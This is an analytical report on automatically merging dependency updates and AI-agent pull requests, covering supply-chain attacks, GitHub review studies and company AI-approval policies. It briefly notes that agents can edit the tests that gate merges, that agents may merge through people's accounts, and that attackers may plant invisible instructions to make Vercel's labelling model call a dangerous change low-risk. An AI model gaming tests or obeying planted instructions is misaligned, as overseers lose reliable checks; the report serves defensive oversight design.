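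Dependabot and Renovate are bots that watch for new versions of the libraries a project uses and open pull requests to update them. Dependabot launched in 2017 and has belonged to GitHub since 2019, and Renovate comes from the company Mend. Their pull requests typically change a version number and a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library in use. The bots follow fixed rules and don't write new code. Some projects merge these pull requests automatically once the tests pass, so a change can reach customers without anyone having read it.

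### The usual policy

Under a convention called semantic versioning, a change in the last part of a version number, such as the date library's move from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2, means a patch, which fixes bugs. A change in the middle number means a minor update, which adds features without breaking programs that use the library. A change in the first number means a major update, which may break those programs.

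Automatic-merge policies usually start from version numbers. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* describes a "gentle" level that merges patches and similar housekeeping, and a "moderate" level, the default since August 2026, that also merges minor updates. The workflow in Nais' *Dependabot auto merge*, written for teams on the Nais application platform, merges everything except major updates, but it does merge major updates to GitHub Actions, the building blocks of automated workflows. That exception looks risky because attackers have targeted GitHub Actions too, according to the security company ReversingLabs.

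The version number reflects only the library maintainers' judgement of what they changed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Java libraries that found breaking changes even in minor and patch releases. So the shop also runs its own tests on the new version. Cambridge tells its teams to choose a level based on how much they trust their tests, not on which types of update the level covers.

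A score can add evidence from other projects. Dependabot's compatibility score is the percentage of other projects whose tests passed after the same update. Renovate gives updates a confidence rating, and according to *Merge confidence*, eligible users can limit automatic merging to those rated "Very High". Mend, which develops Renovate, keeps the formula private, so a company that uses this rule can't tell an auditor exactly how it decides which updates to merge.

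The policy may also delay each new version. Renovate's *Minimum release age* gives the example of a 14-day wait, during which Renovate marks the update as pending.

Finally, the platform merges the pull request. In the example in GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions*, it does this for patches to one named library, once the required tests have passed and the required approvals have been given. A workflow can also give the approval, a practice that predates AI reviewers. An older version of the guide included a workflow that approves any pull request from Dependabot without a person or an AI model looking at it.

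Until January 2026, a maintainer could also have Dependabot merge an update by commenting "@dependabot merge". GitHub (2026) removed this command and four others, and directed users to its ordinary tools for merging and closing pull requests. It cited clarity and reliability, not security, as its reasons. GitHub's own auto-merge feature still works.

### How projects have used the bots

Early results were discouraging. In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied Greenkeeper, a dependency-update bot that has since shut down. Projects that used it updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often, but merged only 32% of its pull requests. Developers distrusted updates after one had broken their code, and some received so many notifications that they ignored them all.

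Dependabot did better in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022), which studied 1,823 projects and about 500,000 of the bot's routine pull requests. Developers merged 70% of them, in a median of about four hours. The sample favours Dependabot, because every project had already merged at least ten of its pull requests. Among 613 JavaScript projects, dependencies were on average 49 days behind the latest version when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. That average had also fallen by about 25 days in the three months before adoption, so the later improvement can't all be attributed to Dependabot.

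Two studies found limited use of fully automatic merging. A study by He and colleagues found that outside tools had automatically merged about 8% of the pull requests it examined. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 of the most popular repositories on GitHub between July 2025 and April 2026. About 14% had used GitHub's automatic merging on at least one Dependabot pull request. That figure does not include projects that rely only on other tools for automatic merging.

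In most projects, a person still merges the updates but may read very little of them. In He and colleagues' survey, about 85% of developers said they responded quickly when an update was safe to merge. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests".

By early 2022, 206 of the 1,823 projects had dropped Dependabot. Only 27 gave reasons, of which nine mentioned too many notifications and three mentioned the lack of built-in automatic merging. Most of the 206 continued to automate updates, either with another bot or with their own automation.

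### What the scores and tests miss

A study by He and colleagues found compatibility scores on only 3.4% of pull requests. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024) explain why in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*. Dependabot shows a score only after at least five projects have tried the same version change, and 83% of the updates checked in the 2024 study had been tried by fewer. Most of the displayed scores were above 90%, but a score of 100% could be based on only five projects, one of which might be the reader's own.

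The tests behind those scores were often weak as well. Of the 579,206 pull requests that Rombaut and colleagues collected, from 2017 to 2021, only 38% had any automated checks. About one check in nine gave no information about compatibility; some only added a label, for example. Developers also merged 28% of the pull requests whose checks had failed. Some probably knew the update hadn't caused the failure, but a team that often overrides its tests can't safely rely on them to merge updates automatically.

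Even good test suites miss many faults in dependency updates. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) created more than a million artificial updates by planting simple faults in the libraries of about 260 well-tested Java projects. On average, the projects' tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries the project used directly and 35% of those in libraries it used indirectly. A tool that traced which changed functions the project could reach caught 74% and 64% respectively, but it also flagged harmless changes.

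If 100 updates each brought such a fault into a library the shop uses directly, its tests would stop about 47 and let the other 53 merge. Most updates bring no fault, so the share of merged updates that break something is far lower than 53%. None of these studies measured that share, or compared updates that merged automatically with those a person had approved. A company therefore can't learn from them how much safety it gives up by removing human approval.

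According to *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks but failed after deployment, affecting users.

### Attacks on new releases

Tests are meant to catch accidental breakage, but an attacker can publish a version that works normally and also steals passwords. He and colleagues report that GitHub did not build automatic merging into Dependabot because, it said, malicious versions could spread without the maintainers' supervision.

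Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 spread in this way through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages from Nx, a build tool. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, these were available for four to five hours, during which they stole access keys and other secrets from thousands of developers. The next month, an attacker tricked a maintainer into revealing login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and other packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The altered code redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed up for about two hours. In March 2026, someone used a stolen account to publish versions of axios, a library for sending web requests, that gave the attacker remote control of the computers that installed them.

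These attacks weaken the case for merging updates immediately, but they do little to strengthen the case for human approval. A maintainer who looked at the chalk update within those two hours would have seen a new version number and probably approved it. The review might also have come too late, because testing an update means installing it, and npm packages can run scripts during installation. A malicious version can therefore steal secrets from the test system before anyone decides whether to merge.

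Delaying updates helps more. The developer William Woodruff argued in November 2025 that projects should wait before adopting any new version. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that in eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, attackers had less than a week before someone found the problem. Renovate had offered a waiting period since 2019, but for a different reason. Authors can withdraw a package from npm within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it.

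Few projects chose to delay updates while the delay was optional. Dependabot had offered the setting since July 2025, but by the end of April 2026 only 135 of the 1,462 repositories studied by Tanaka and colleagues had used it. The most common delay was seven days. Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the motive was clear, and many of those projects added the setting because a scanning tool had flagged that it was missing.

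Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a new version is at least three days old before opening a pull request for a routine update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Because the delay comes before the pull request, it also protects the test system. Updates that fix known security holes still open immediately, and projects can change the delay or turn it off.

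GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the three-day wait on a review of 21 attacks between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. Waiting would do little against a backdoor that lies dormant for weeks, or against a maintainer who sabotages their own library. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't establish either three or seven days as the best period.

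*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to update rely on someone else to install the bad version first. If everyone waited three days, an attack that can be noticed only in use might just be discovered three days later. The objection is weaker where researchers and automated scanners find the malicious code by inspecting the package, because nobody has to be harmed first. How well waiting would work if everyone did it depends on how many attacks are found by inspection.

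### How far this applies to agents' changes

Automatically merging code from agents also relies on tests, so it has the same weakness Hejderup and Gousios measured. Agents can also edit the tests, which update bots don't do. When Luo and colleagues tested agents on upgrades, they guarded against this by grading the results with tests the agents never saw. A company that merges agents' work automatically could require a person to approve any change to the tests it uses to decide what to merge.

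A team can usually undo a bad dependency update by returning to the old version, and it can often revert an agent's change just as quickly. But removing the Nx packages didn't recover the stolen keys, and reverting a faulty refund calculation doesn't bring back money the shop has already paid out.

The narrow scope of a dependency update is harder to reproduce with AI agents. Software can confirm that an update's pull request changes only a version number and a lockfile. A company can restrict an agent to certain files, but the agent can still write anything in them. The agent tasks most similar to dependency updates are repetitive ones with results that a program can check, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor.

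An agent's pull request is in one respect easier to review than a dependency update, because it shows all the code the agent wrote. A one-line version change can bring in thousands of lines of new library code, none of which appears in the pull request.

The largest difference is that a library has an outside author and other users. Its authors may have reviewed the new code before publishing it, and *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) proposes a tool to measure how much of an update was reviewed in this way. Waiting to adopt an update works because thousands of other projects may run the new version, and researchers may inspect it, before the shop does. If an agent writes a new refund calculation for the shop, leaving the pull request open for three days reveals nothing, because nobody else is using the code. The shop could release the change to a few customers first, but then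 its own customers would be the ones to find any fault.

### When an agent repairs an update

Some pull requests now combine both types of change. When a new version breaks the shop's code, someone has to adapt that code, and companies have begun giving this work to agents. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that the company's older automation handled much routine maintenance, but moderately complex migrations still took many hours of human work. Spotify hoped a coding agent could take over that work.

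These repairs are much less reliable than ordinary updates. Luo and colleagues gave agents 203 real upgrades that had required changes to the project's own code. The best combination, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 49.3% of them. Agents often fixed some of the affected files and missed others. These were the hard cases, since the researchers had excluded any update that worked without repair. Newer models may do better. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) estimates that such cases are a small share of routine updates, and argues against sending every update to an agent.

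A policy that automatically merges pull requests from update bots can also merge code that an AI agent adds to repair an update. GitHub's example workflow checks that Dependabot opened the pull request, which remains true after an agent adds a commit. If the update is a patch and the tests pass, the agent's code could merge under a rule that the company adopted for version number changes. To prevent this, the company can cancel automatic merging when anyone other than the update bot pushes a commit, and require the same review as for other agent-written code.

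## Who approves agent changes in public repositories

In GitHub's public repositories, people's accounts still merge nearly all the pull requests that coding agents write, but often the same account submitted the change and nobody else commented on or reviewed it. Researchers know this from GitHub's public log, which lists the accounts that opened, reviewed and merged each pull request.

Most of these studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by AI agents, and keep only repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). They therefore cover many of the same pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, so they don't independently confirm each other.

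### Pull requests with no recorded human review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in these repositories. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. That leaves 16% with any recorded human participation, which could be as little as a comment telling an agent to fix a failed test. (One sentence in the paper says that 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests had both human and AI reviewers. The paper's own counts give 31.09%.)

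In the repositories where AIDev samples both agents' and people's pull requests, the two groups got human attention at about the same rate, with no recorded human participation in 69.9% of agents' pull requests and 69.2% of people's. The repository mattered more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Duma and colleagues found that 29% of agent pull requests in those repositories had no review of any kind, compared with 74% in AIDev's other repositories.

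The mix of agents in a dataset also affects the rate of merges without review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted "silent" merges, where nobody but the author commented or reviewed. For pull requests opened in June and July 2025, the silent merge rate was 79% in AIDev and 49% in a second dataset. OpenAI's Codex wrote 77% of the AIDev pull requests in their sample and accounted for 90% of the silent merges there, but wrote only 11% of the agent pull requests in the second dataset.

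These rates may also be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full histories of 2,860 repositories that had both human and agent pull requests. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests.

Projects that skipped human review seem to have done so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This resembles informal risk tiers, though a weakened test can let later faults through.

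Some riskier changes also went unreviewed. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agent pull requests that changed both an application and its deployment infrastructure, most often the configuration of automated tests and releases. In matched samples, 43% of these merged silently in AIDev and 56% in the second dataset, compared with 19% of similar human pull requests. The 56% and 19% figures come from only about 80 pull requests each.

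### The person who started the agent

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to correct the password text, reads the result and merges it. The engineer is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but has reviewed their own work if the agent is only a tool.

Agarwal and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. They sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review, then averaged the shares across projects:

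| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as the author, about 25% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If that person counts as a reviewer, the figure for agents rises to about 66%. GitHub's rule that requesters can't supply the required approval for Copilot's work takes the first view. (The 34.5% is higher than the recent 12% because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.)

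Researchers often infer who approved an agent's change from the accounts involved. Farrag (2026) explains in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, while Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor use the developer's own account. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79% of merged agent pull requests from people's accounts had no comment or review from anyone else. The figure was under 2% for agent pull requests from bot accounts and 20% for pull requests people wrote themselves.

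Whether a comment counts as outside feedback depends on who is recorded as the pull request's author. When Copilot opens a pull request, a comment from the engineer who requested it, asking for another edit, counts as outside feedback. If the same engineer uses Codex, the engineer is the recorded author and the comment doesn't count. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these counts that bot accounts attract vastly more scrutiny.

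Soualhi and Suleiman tried to exclude maintainers who use agents to speed up their own work. They compared 2,232 pull requests from accounts with no formal association with the repository. People other than the author reviewed 64% of the agents' pull requests and 83% of the human ones, and the gap remained after adjusting for the size of the change and the repository's popularity. This is better evidence that agents' changes received less independent review in mid-2025. It isn't conclusive, because a bot account may have no formal association with a repository even when a maintainer instructs it.

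### Who merges, and who decided to

The account that submits an agent's pull request usually merges it as well. This was true of 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones, according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026).

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 completed agent pull requests by who initiated and who approved them. Their "initiator" is the account behind the first recorded commit, and their "approver" is the account that merged the change, even if no one submitted an approving review. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude".

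By this measure, agents initiated at least 96% of pull requests involving Cursor, Devin or Copilot, while people initiated at least 95% of those involving OpenAI's tools or Claude Code. Chung and Hassan interpret this as a difference in who leads the work, with the first group of tools acting as collaborators and the second as assistants. But the difference may largely reflect which accounts the tools use. Codex and Claude Code usually work through the developer's account, so an agent that wrote a whole change from a one-line prompt could appear in the log as a person.

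Bots merged only 54 of the pull requests, or 0.24% of all merges. A person had already reviewed 33 of these, so the bot was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone may have set the repository to merge changes automatically once the tests passed, or waived a rule for that change, or an agent may have decided by itself. All three look the same in the log, which records who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

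Chung and Hassan therefore treat these 21 cases, 0.07% of the total, as an upper limit on merges that agents decided themselves, but this limit covers only merges by bot accounts. Agents can also merge through people's accounts, as *Who Approved This?* found in one company's private records, and Chung and Hassan's method would count those merges as human. Bot accounts rarely merged agents' work, but people did not necessarily decide all the other merges.

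### When one AI product reviews another's work

The largest study of AI reviewers, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), covers 2,830,284 pull requests by agents, identified in public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one detected AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 cases that had both kinds of review.

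AI reviews of agents' pull requests barely existed at the start of 2025. In the first quarter, AI products reviewed 40 of their own pull requests and 57 of other products'. By the third quarter, those counts had risen to 57,080 and 25,492. Agents' pull requests were rare before 2025, so these counts don't show how much the share reviewed by AI grew.

The products differ greatly in how often they reviewed their own work:

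| Product that wrote the change | Pull requests with an AI review | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 583 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 478 | 0% |

A pull request counts twice here if both the product that wrote it and another product reviewed it. Copilot's high figure may reflect how GitHub packages its tools, since customers who write code with Copilot can easily have it review that code too. Copilot was also the most common reviewer of other products' work, mainly Codex's.

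One product can run several models, and different products can use the same model. Copilot's 95.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model checked its own work that often, and a review by a different product doesn't guarantee a different model. Even Jules and Gemini Code Assist, both from Google, count as different products. The dataset can't show how often the author and reviewer shared blind spots, because that depends on their models, which public records rarely identify.

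Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also collected only AI reviews, so they couldn't tell whether a person had reviewed the same pull request. The 8.8% therefore includes any pull requests that both AI and people reviewed. In Duma and colleagues' sample, people took part in about 35% of the agent pull requests that had an AI review.

A review by an AI tool doesn't necessarily include an approval. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests with review comments, including 281 that only AI tools had reviewed. In all 281, the AI tools commented without approving the change or requesting changes. 127 of these pull requests were still merged, either because a person decided to merge them or because the repository didn't require an approval.

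Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers cannot approve changes by themselves. This is no longer true of Copilot, whose approvals have been able to count towards GitHub's approval requirements since September 2026. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data ends five months earlier, so the Copilot reviews in it could not count towards those requirements.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fix slow software, counted approvals in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged.

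### What the public record misses

A maintainer may read a change carefully and leave no record except the merge. Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it silently. Their counts would also miss the reading that LLVM requires of contributors before they submit AI-generated code. The share of changes that nobody read must therefore be lower than the share with no recorded review, but the difference can't be measured from the log.

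Researchers also miss agents that leave no marker. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb began with 4.56 million candidate pull requests and discarded 38% of them, nearly always because the only sign of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose. Their counts are therefore minimums, but the 8.8% could be too high or too low. If agents wrote all the discarded pull requests and none had an AI review, the true share would be 5.4%. If many had one, the share could be higher than 8.8%.

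Undisclosed agent pull requests may outnumber disclosed ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counts 27,842 "silent" agent pull requests and 10,779 "disclosed" ones. A search for disclosures alone would have missed 72% of the total.

Missing markers also distort comparisons between agents and people. AIDev labels 6,618 pull requests as human, but Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of them after finding that bots or agents had written them. Yoshioka and colleagues used all 6,618, so their figure for people includes some pull requests written by bots or agents.

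Qi and colleagues report that a later version of AIDev holds 2.7 million agent pull requests, but only 71,677, or less than 3%, are in repositories with more than 100 stars. Many of the rest may come from hobby projects run by one person, who has no colleague to ask for a review. An unreviewed merge in such a project doesn't mean that an organization decided to trust an agent. Such differences between repositories may help explain why only 8.8% of pull requests in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's broad dataset had an AI review, compared with about 35% in Duma and colleagues' sample of popular repositories.

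Filtering by stars removes many hobby projects, but it doesn't make the sample resemble company projects. A popular open-source project may depend on a few volunteers, while a company can require its employees to review each other's work. None of these datasets covers private company repositories.

Large changes can also be missing from the data. GitHub doesn't list the changed files for some very large pull requests, so Soualhi and Suleiman had to exclude 5,015 of the 26,870 pull requests in their AIDev sample. Claude Code wrote 5,004 of the excluded ones, which left only 291 of its pull requests in the sample. Their AIDev results therefore provide little evidence about how people reviewed Claude Code's work, particularly its largest changes.

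Researchers usually can't see a repository's approval rules either, because GitHub shows branch protection settings only to people with administrative access. When a change merges without an approval, researchers can't tell whether the rules allowed it or someone bypassed them.

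## Company reports on approving low-risk changes automatically

Several companies that let AI approve low-risk changes have published information missing from GitHub's public log, including some of the rules a change had to satisfy and some of its effects in production. Their reports explain well how risk tiers work but are weaker evidence that the tiers are safe, because each company was describing its own system, often within weeks of turning it on. Vercel and Ona also sell tools of the kind they describe.

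### What makes a change low-risk

Most policies start with the part of the system a change affects. Changes to logins, permissions, payments, stored data or infrastructure usually go to a person. According to the newsletter of PostHog, an analytics company, its approval agent also passes any pull request containing a word on a deny-list, which covers topics such as security and privacy, to a human reviewer.

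Companies disagree about whether to judge a change's risk by its size. Ona sends changes of 1,000 lines or more to a person, but Rootly replaced its rule about small pull requests with a label for what would happen if the change broke. A one-line configuration change that takes effect at once can do more harm than 3,000 lines behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off until someone turns it on. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) gives a similar example from the backup company Rewind: a 12-line change that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take the service down.

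A size limit can still be useful for other reasons. Rewind doesn't ask its AI to review more than about 10,000 lines, because no reviewer can keep that much in mind. Intercom's agent refuses large changes, which encourages engineers to split them into pieces that are easier to undo.

Some changes can't be undone. If a new retention policy deletes customers' old backups, restoring the previous policy won't bring them back. The person making the change can matter too. PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* lists the engineer's familiarity with the part of the system being changed among the things its agent was built to consider.

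### Fixed rules and model judgements

Ordinary software can check file paths and count lines, but deciding whether a change described as a cleanup alters a program's behaviour takes judgement. Companies use a language model for that, and must then decide whether the final decision should rest with the model or a fixed rule.

At Rewind, more than a dozen specialist AI reviewers report problems, and ordinary code turns their findings into a decision. The code sends changes to certain files to a person regardless of what the reviewers found. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes a different process at Assembled, which makes customer-support software. Two AI tools review each change separately, and a third model decides whether to approve it, using some fixed limits and some rules that need interpretation. Rewind's decisions are easier to explain to an auditor, but its code can still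 approve a bad change if all the AI reviewers miss the problem.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, supports breaking the judgement of risk into parts. A model that used separate measurements of each change predicted incidents better than language models that classified the whole change. The first model caught 78.8% of the risky changes in past data. About 5% of changes at Prime Video cause incidents, so in 1,000 changes it would flag about 39 of the 50 or so that cause incidents and clear the other 11.

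### What each tier requires

A low-risk change usually needs passing tests and an AI approval, while a high-risk one needs a person's approval. Some companies still have a person merge low-risk changes. At Ona a person merges every change, and at Rewind a person must merge anything an agent wrote and becomes accountable for it.

If Rewind's AI finds a bug in a low-risk change, it sends the change back for a fix and reviews it again without involving a colleague. This saves reviewers' time but carries the risk of repeated resubmissions described earlier.

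Review tiers that depend on informal agreement may not last. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a client's team that allowed any change to merge with only an AI's approval. The team had agreed informally that people would still review riskier changes, but within a few weeks, under pressure to deliver, engineers stopped asking for those reviews. The team also never invested in automated tests, which it had called more important.

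Ona avoids part of this problem by not letting engineers classify their own changes, but engineers can still adapt their work to the rules. Engineers at Assembled began adding test evidence and splitting up large changes, which Wang welcomes. But an engineer could also split a risky change into pieces that each look harmless, and Assembled tracks each engineer's approval rate partly to spot people gaming the policy.

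### Trials, rule changes and the off switch

Companies often begin with a trial in which the AI's verdicts don't affect merging. Rewind first tested its AI reviewers on about 3,000 old pull requests, then ran them for a week across more than 400 repositories. It required 90% agreement with human reviewers before letting the AI approve anything. In the trial and the first week of live use, people agreed with about 99% of the AI's approvals on changes they also reviewed.

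Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test if they approve nearly everything, because an AI that approves everything will usually agree with them. PostHog designed its agent partly by studying pull requests that people had approved without changes, and a reader of its newsletter asked whether the agent did more than copy human rubber-stamping. A better trial would include past changes that caused failures and count how many the AI would have approved.

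Rewind keeps its rules in a file with code owners, and the AI can't edit its own prompts. Engineers can tell the AI to stop reporting a type of finding they consider noise, but that exception expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. This guards against the policy gradually loosening without anyone deciding that it should.

After launch, people need to keep checking the approvals. Assembled reviewed the quality of its approvals daily at first, then less often. Rewind reads a sample of its AI's comments every quarter and compares revert rates for AI-approved and human-approved changes. Any Rewind engineer can also turn off automatic approval for a single pull request by asking for a human reviewer in a comment.

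### Vercel

Vercel's largest repository contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A Gemini model labels each one high or low risk. It must quote lines from the change before choosing a label, and it chooses "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. Changes to 100 or more files always count as high risk, and a person must always review changes to files protected by code owners.

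A low-risk label is enough for automatic approval. Vercel describes no separate search for bugs, so approval mainly means that a mistake would do little harm, not that the code is correct. The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk. The rest could merge without human review unless they touch a protected file.

Vercel also tries to stop people from manipulating the model. It removes invisible characters that could carry instructions and never automatically approves a first-time contributor's work. Vercel says a successful attack could, at worst, get one low-risk change approved. But an attacker would want the model to label a dangerous change as low-risk, so the worst case depends on which files the code-owner rules leave unprotected.

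Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt while the labels had no effect. It then showed engineers the labels and reasons, and later let low-risk labels trigger approval. It would have ended the experiment if engineers' sentiment turned negative, or if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate. The limit for reverts was 5.1%, which is 13 times the rate Vercel later found for low-risk changes that people had reviewed. Vercel also had a 1% safety threshold, which is a more useful limit for low-risk changes.

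AI approval now lets 58% of pull requests merge without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Engineers also merge more in the evenings and at weekends, when fewer colleagues may be around to notice a problem.

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so these numbers don't show that either group was safer.

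Vercel calls the 513 changes a control group, but engineers had chosen to have them reviewed. They may have asked for a review when they were less sure of their work, in which case those changes were riskier to begin with.

Vercel concludes that mandatory review was "already theater" because human reviewers had approved most pull requests without comment, but its later results don't fully support this. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes whose reviews raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The model's warnings may have prompted some of these concerns. Still, the rise suggests that reviewers had useful comments to contribute but had been overloaded.

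The only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change high-risk, but a person approved it.

### Intercom

Intercom gives parts of the review to separate agents. One judges the description of the problem, another checks whether the code matches the description, and others look for logical errors or safety concerns. Any engineer can ask for a human review instead. Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system.

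The pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, none of which were reverted. In the first four weeks of wider use, another 497 pull requests written by AI reached production with only AI approval.

The revert rates Intercom reports are striking:

| Code | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (runs on servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (runs in the user's browser) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

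These revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, reports on the Fin ideas site that agents write all the code in 93.6% of pull requests. AI approves only 19% of pull requests, so people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work. If the revert rates come from the same period, the low rate for AI-written code mostly reflects code that people approved.

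The human-written changes are also unusual. At a company where agents write nearly all the code, engineers may write it by hand mainly when a task is too difficult or delicate for an agent. Such changes would probably be reverted often, whoever reviewed them.

Intercom adds that people had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. That would be expected if people had approved almost every change. To compare human and automatic approval, Intercom would need to know how often similar changes failed under each.

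### Customer.io

Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers, uses AI to assess each change in three steps, as Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The AI first measures complexity from the lines, files and components involved. It then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions. Last, it considers tests, monitoring and rollback plans. The order matters because good tests can make a complex change safer without making it simpler. Changes to the system's architecture or infrastructure always go to a person.

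In one case, a developer wrote a job to find inactive users. The job needed only their IDs and activity, but it also sent their names and email addresses to an outside service, which would have stored them. The tests passed, but the AI traced the data through the code and sent the change to a person.

The AI approves over 60% of pull requests, and those merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all pull requests before the system. Simple changes were probably already merging faster than average, so this comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. High-risk changes took about a day to get approval, and Bates doesn't report a new median for all pull requests.

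Over three months, Customer.io merged more than 500 AI-approved changes without a production incident. If each change has the same independent chance of causing an incident, this record excludes rates above roughly 0.6% at 95% confidence, because at that rate 500 changes would have only about a 5% chance of causing no incidents. By the same calculation, Intercom's pilot of about 100 changes excludes only rates above 3%.

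A rate of 0.6% would mean about three incidents every 500 changes. If each incident cost $500,000, the expected loss would be $3,000 per change. By the expected-loss rule described earlier, a $50 human review would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one in 60 incidents.

The record also can't show whether AI approval made incidents somewhat more common. If simple changes normally cause one incident in 1,000, a company has a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 changes. If AI approval doubled that rate, the chance would still be 37%. The most recent of the 500 changes also had little time to cause incidents before Customer.io counted the results.

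### Ona

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes Ona's policy, in which an AI reviews every pull request and a person also reviews any change that is not low-risk. A low-risk change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch database migrations, infrastructure or test configuration, login or permission logic, audit logging or monitoring, or the definitions that programs use to exchange data.

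To prepare for automatic approval, Ona spent two weeks identifying pull requests that the human reviewer had approved without adding anything else. Ona was also encouraged that engineers accepted 88% of the agent's comments. That shows the comments were useful, but whether an approval is safe depends on the problems the agent doesn't mention.

Ona treats a change of AI model as a material change to its policy, yet Stark also writes, "Swap the model and the system still works." Both can be true if Stark means that the same procedure can be used with a new model. Evidence gathered with the old model still wouldn't show how well the procedure works with the new one, which may miss defects the old one caught even if it is better on average. North includes this risk among 13 ways Rewind's system could fail.

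Stark doesn't say what tests a new model has to pass. Ona could first try the model on recent changes and on old changes known to be faulty, without letting it approve any. But a short trial can't replace a long safety record. At Customer.io's pace, collecting 500 approvals takes up to three months, so a company that changed models every quarter would never know much more about any one model than Customer.io's record shows.

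In the four weeks after automatic approval began, Ona's median lead time fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1. A team of about the same size merged 4,149 pull requests, up from 1,316. Engineers had started making smaller pull requests, so they didn't necessarily do three times as much work. Ona had also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. The report gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so it doesn't show whether approval stayed safe.

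### Why a lower revert rate proves little

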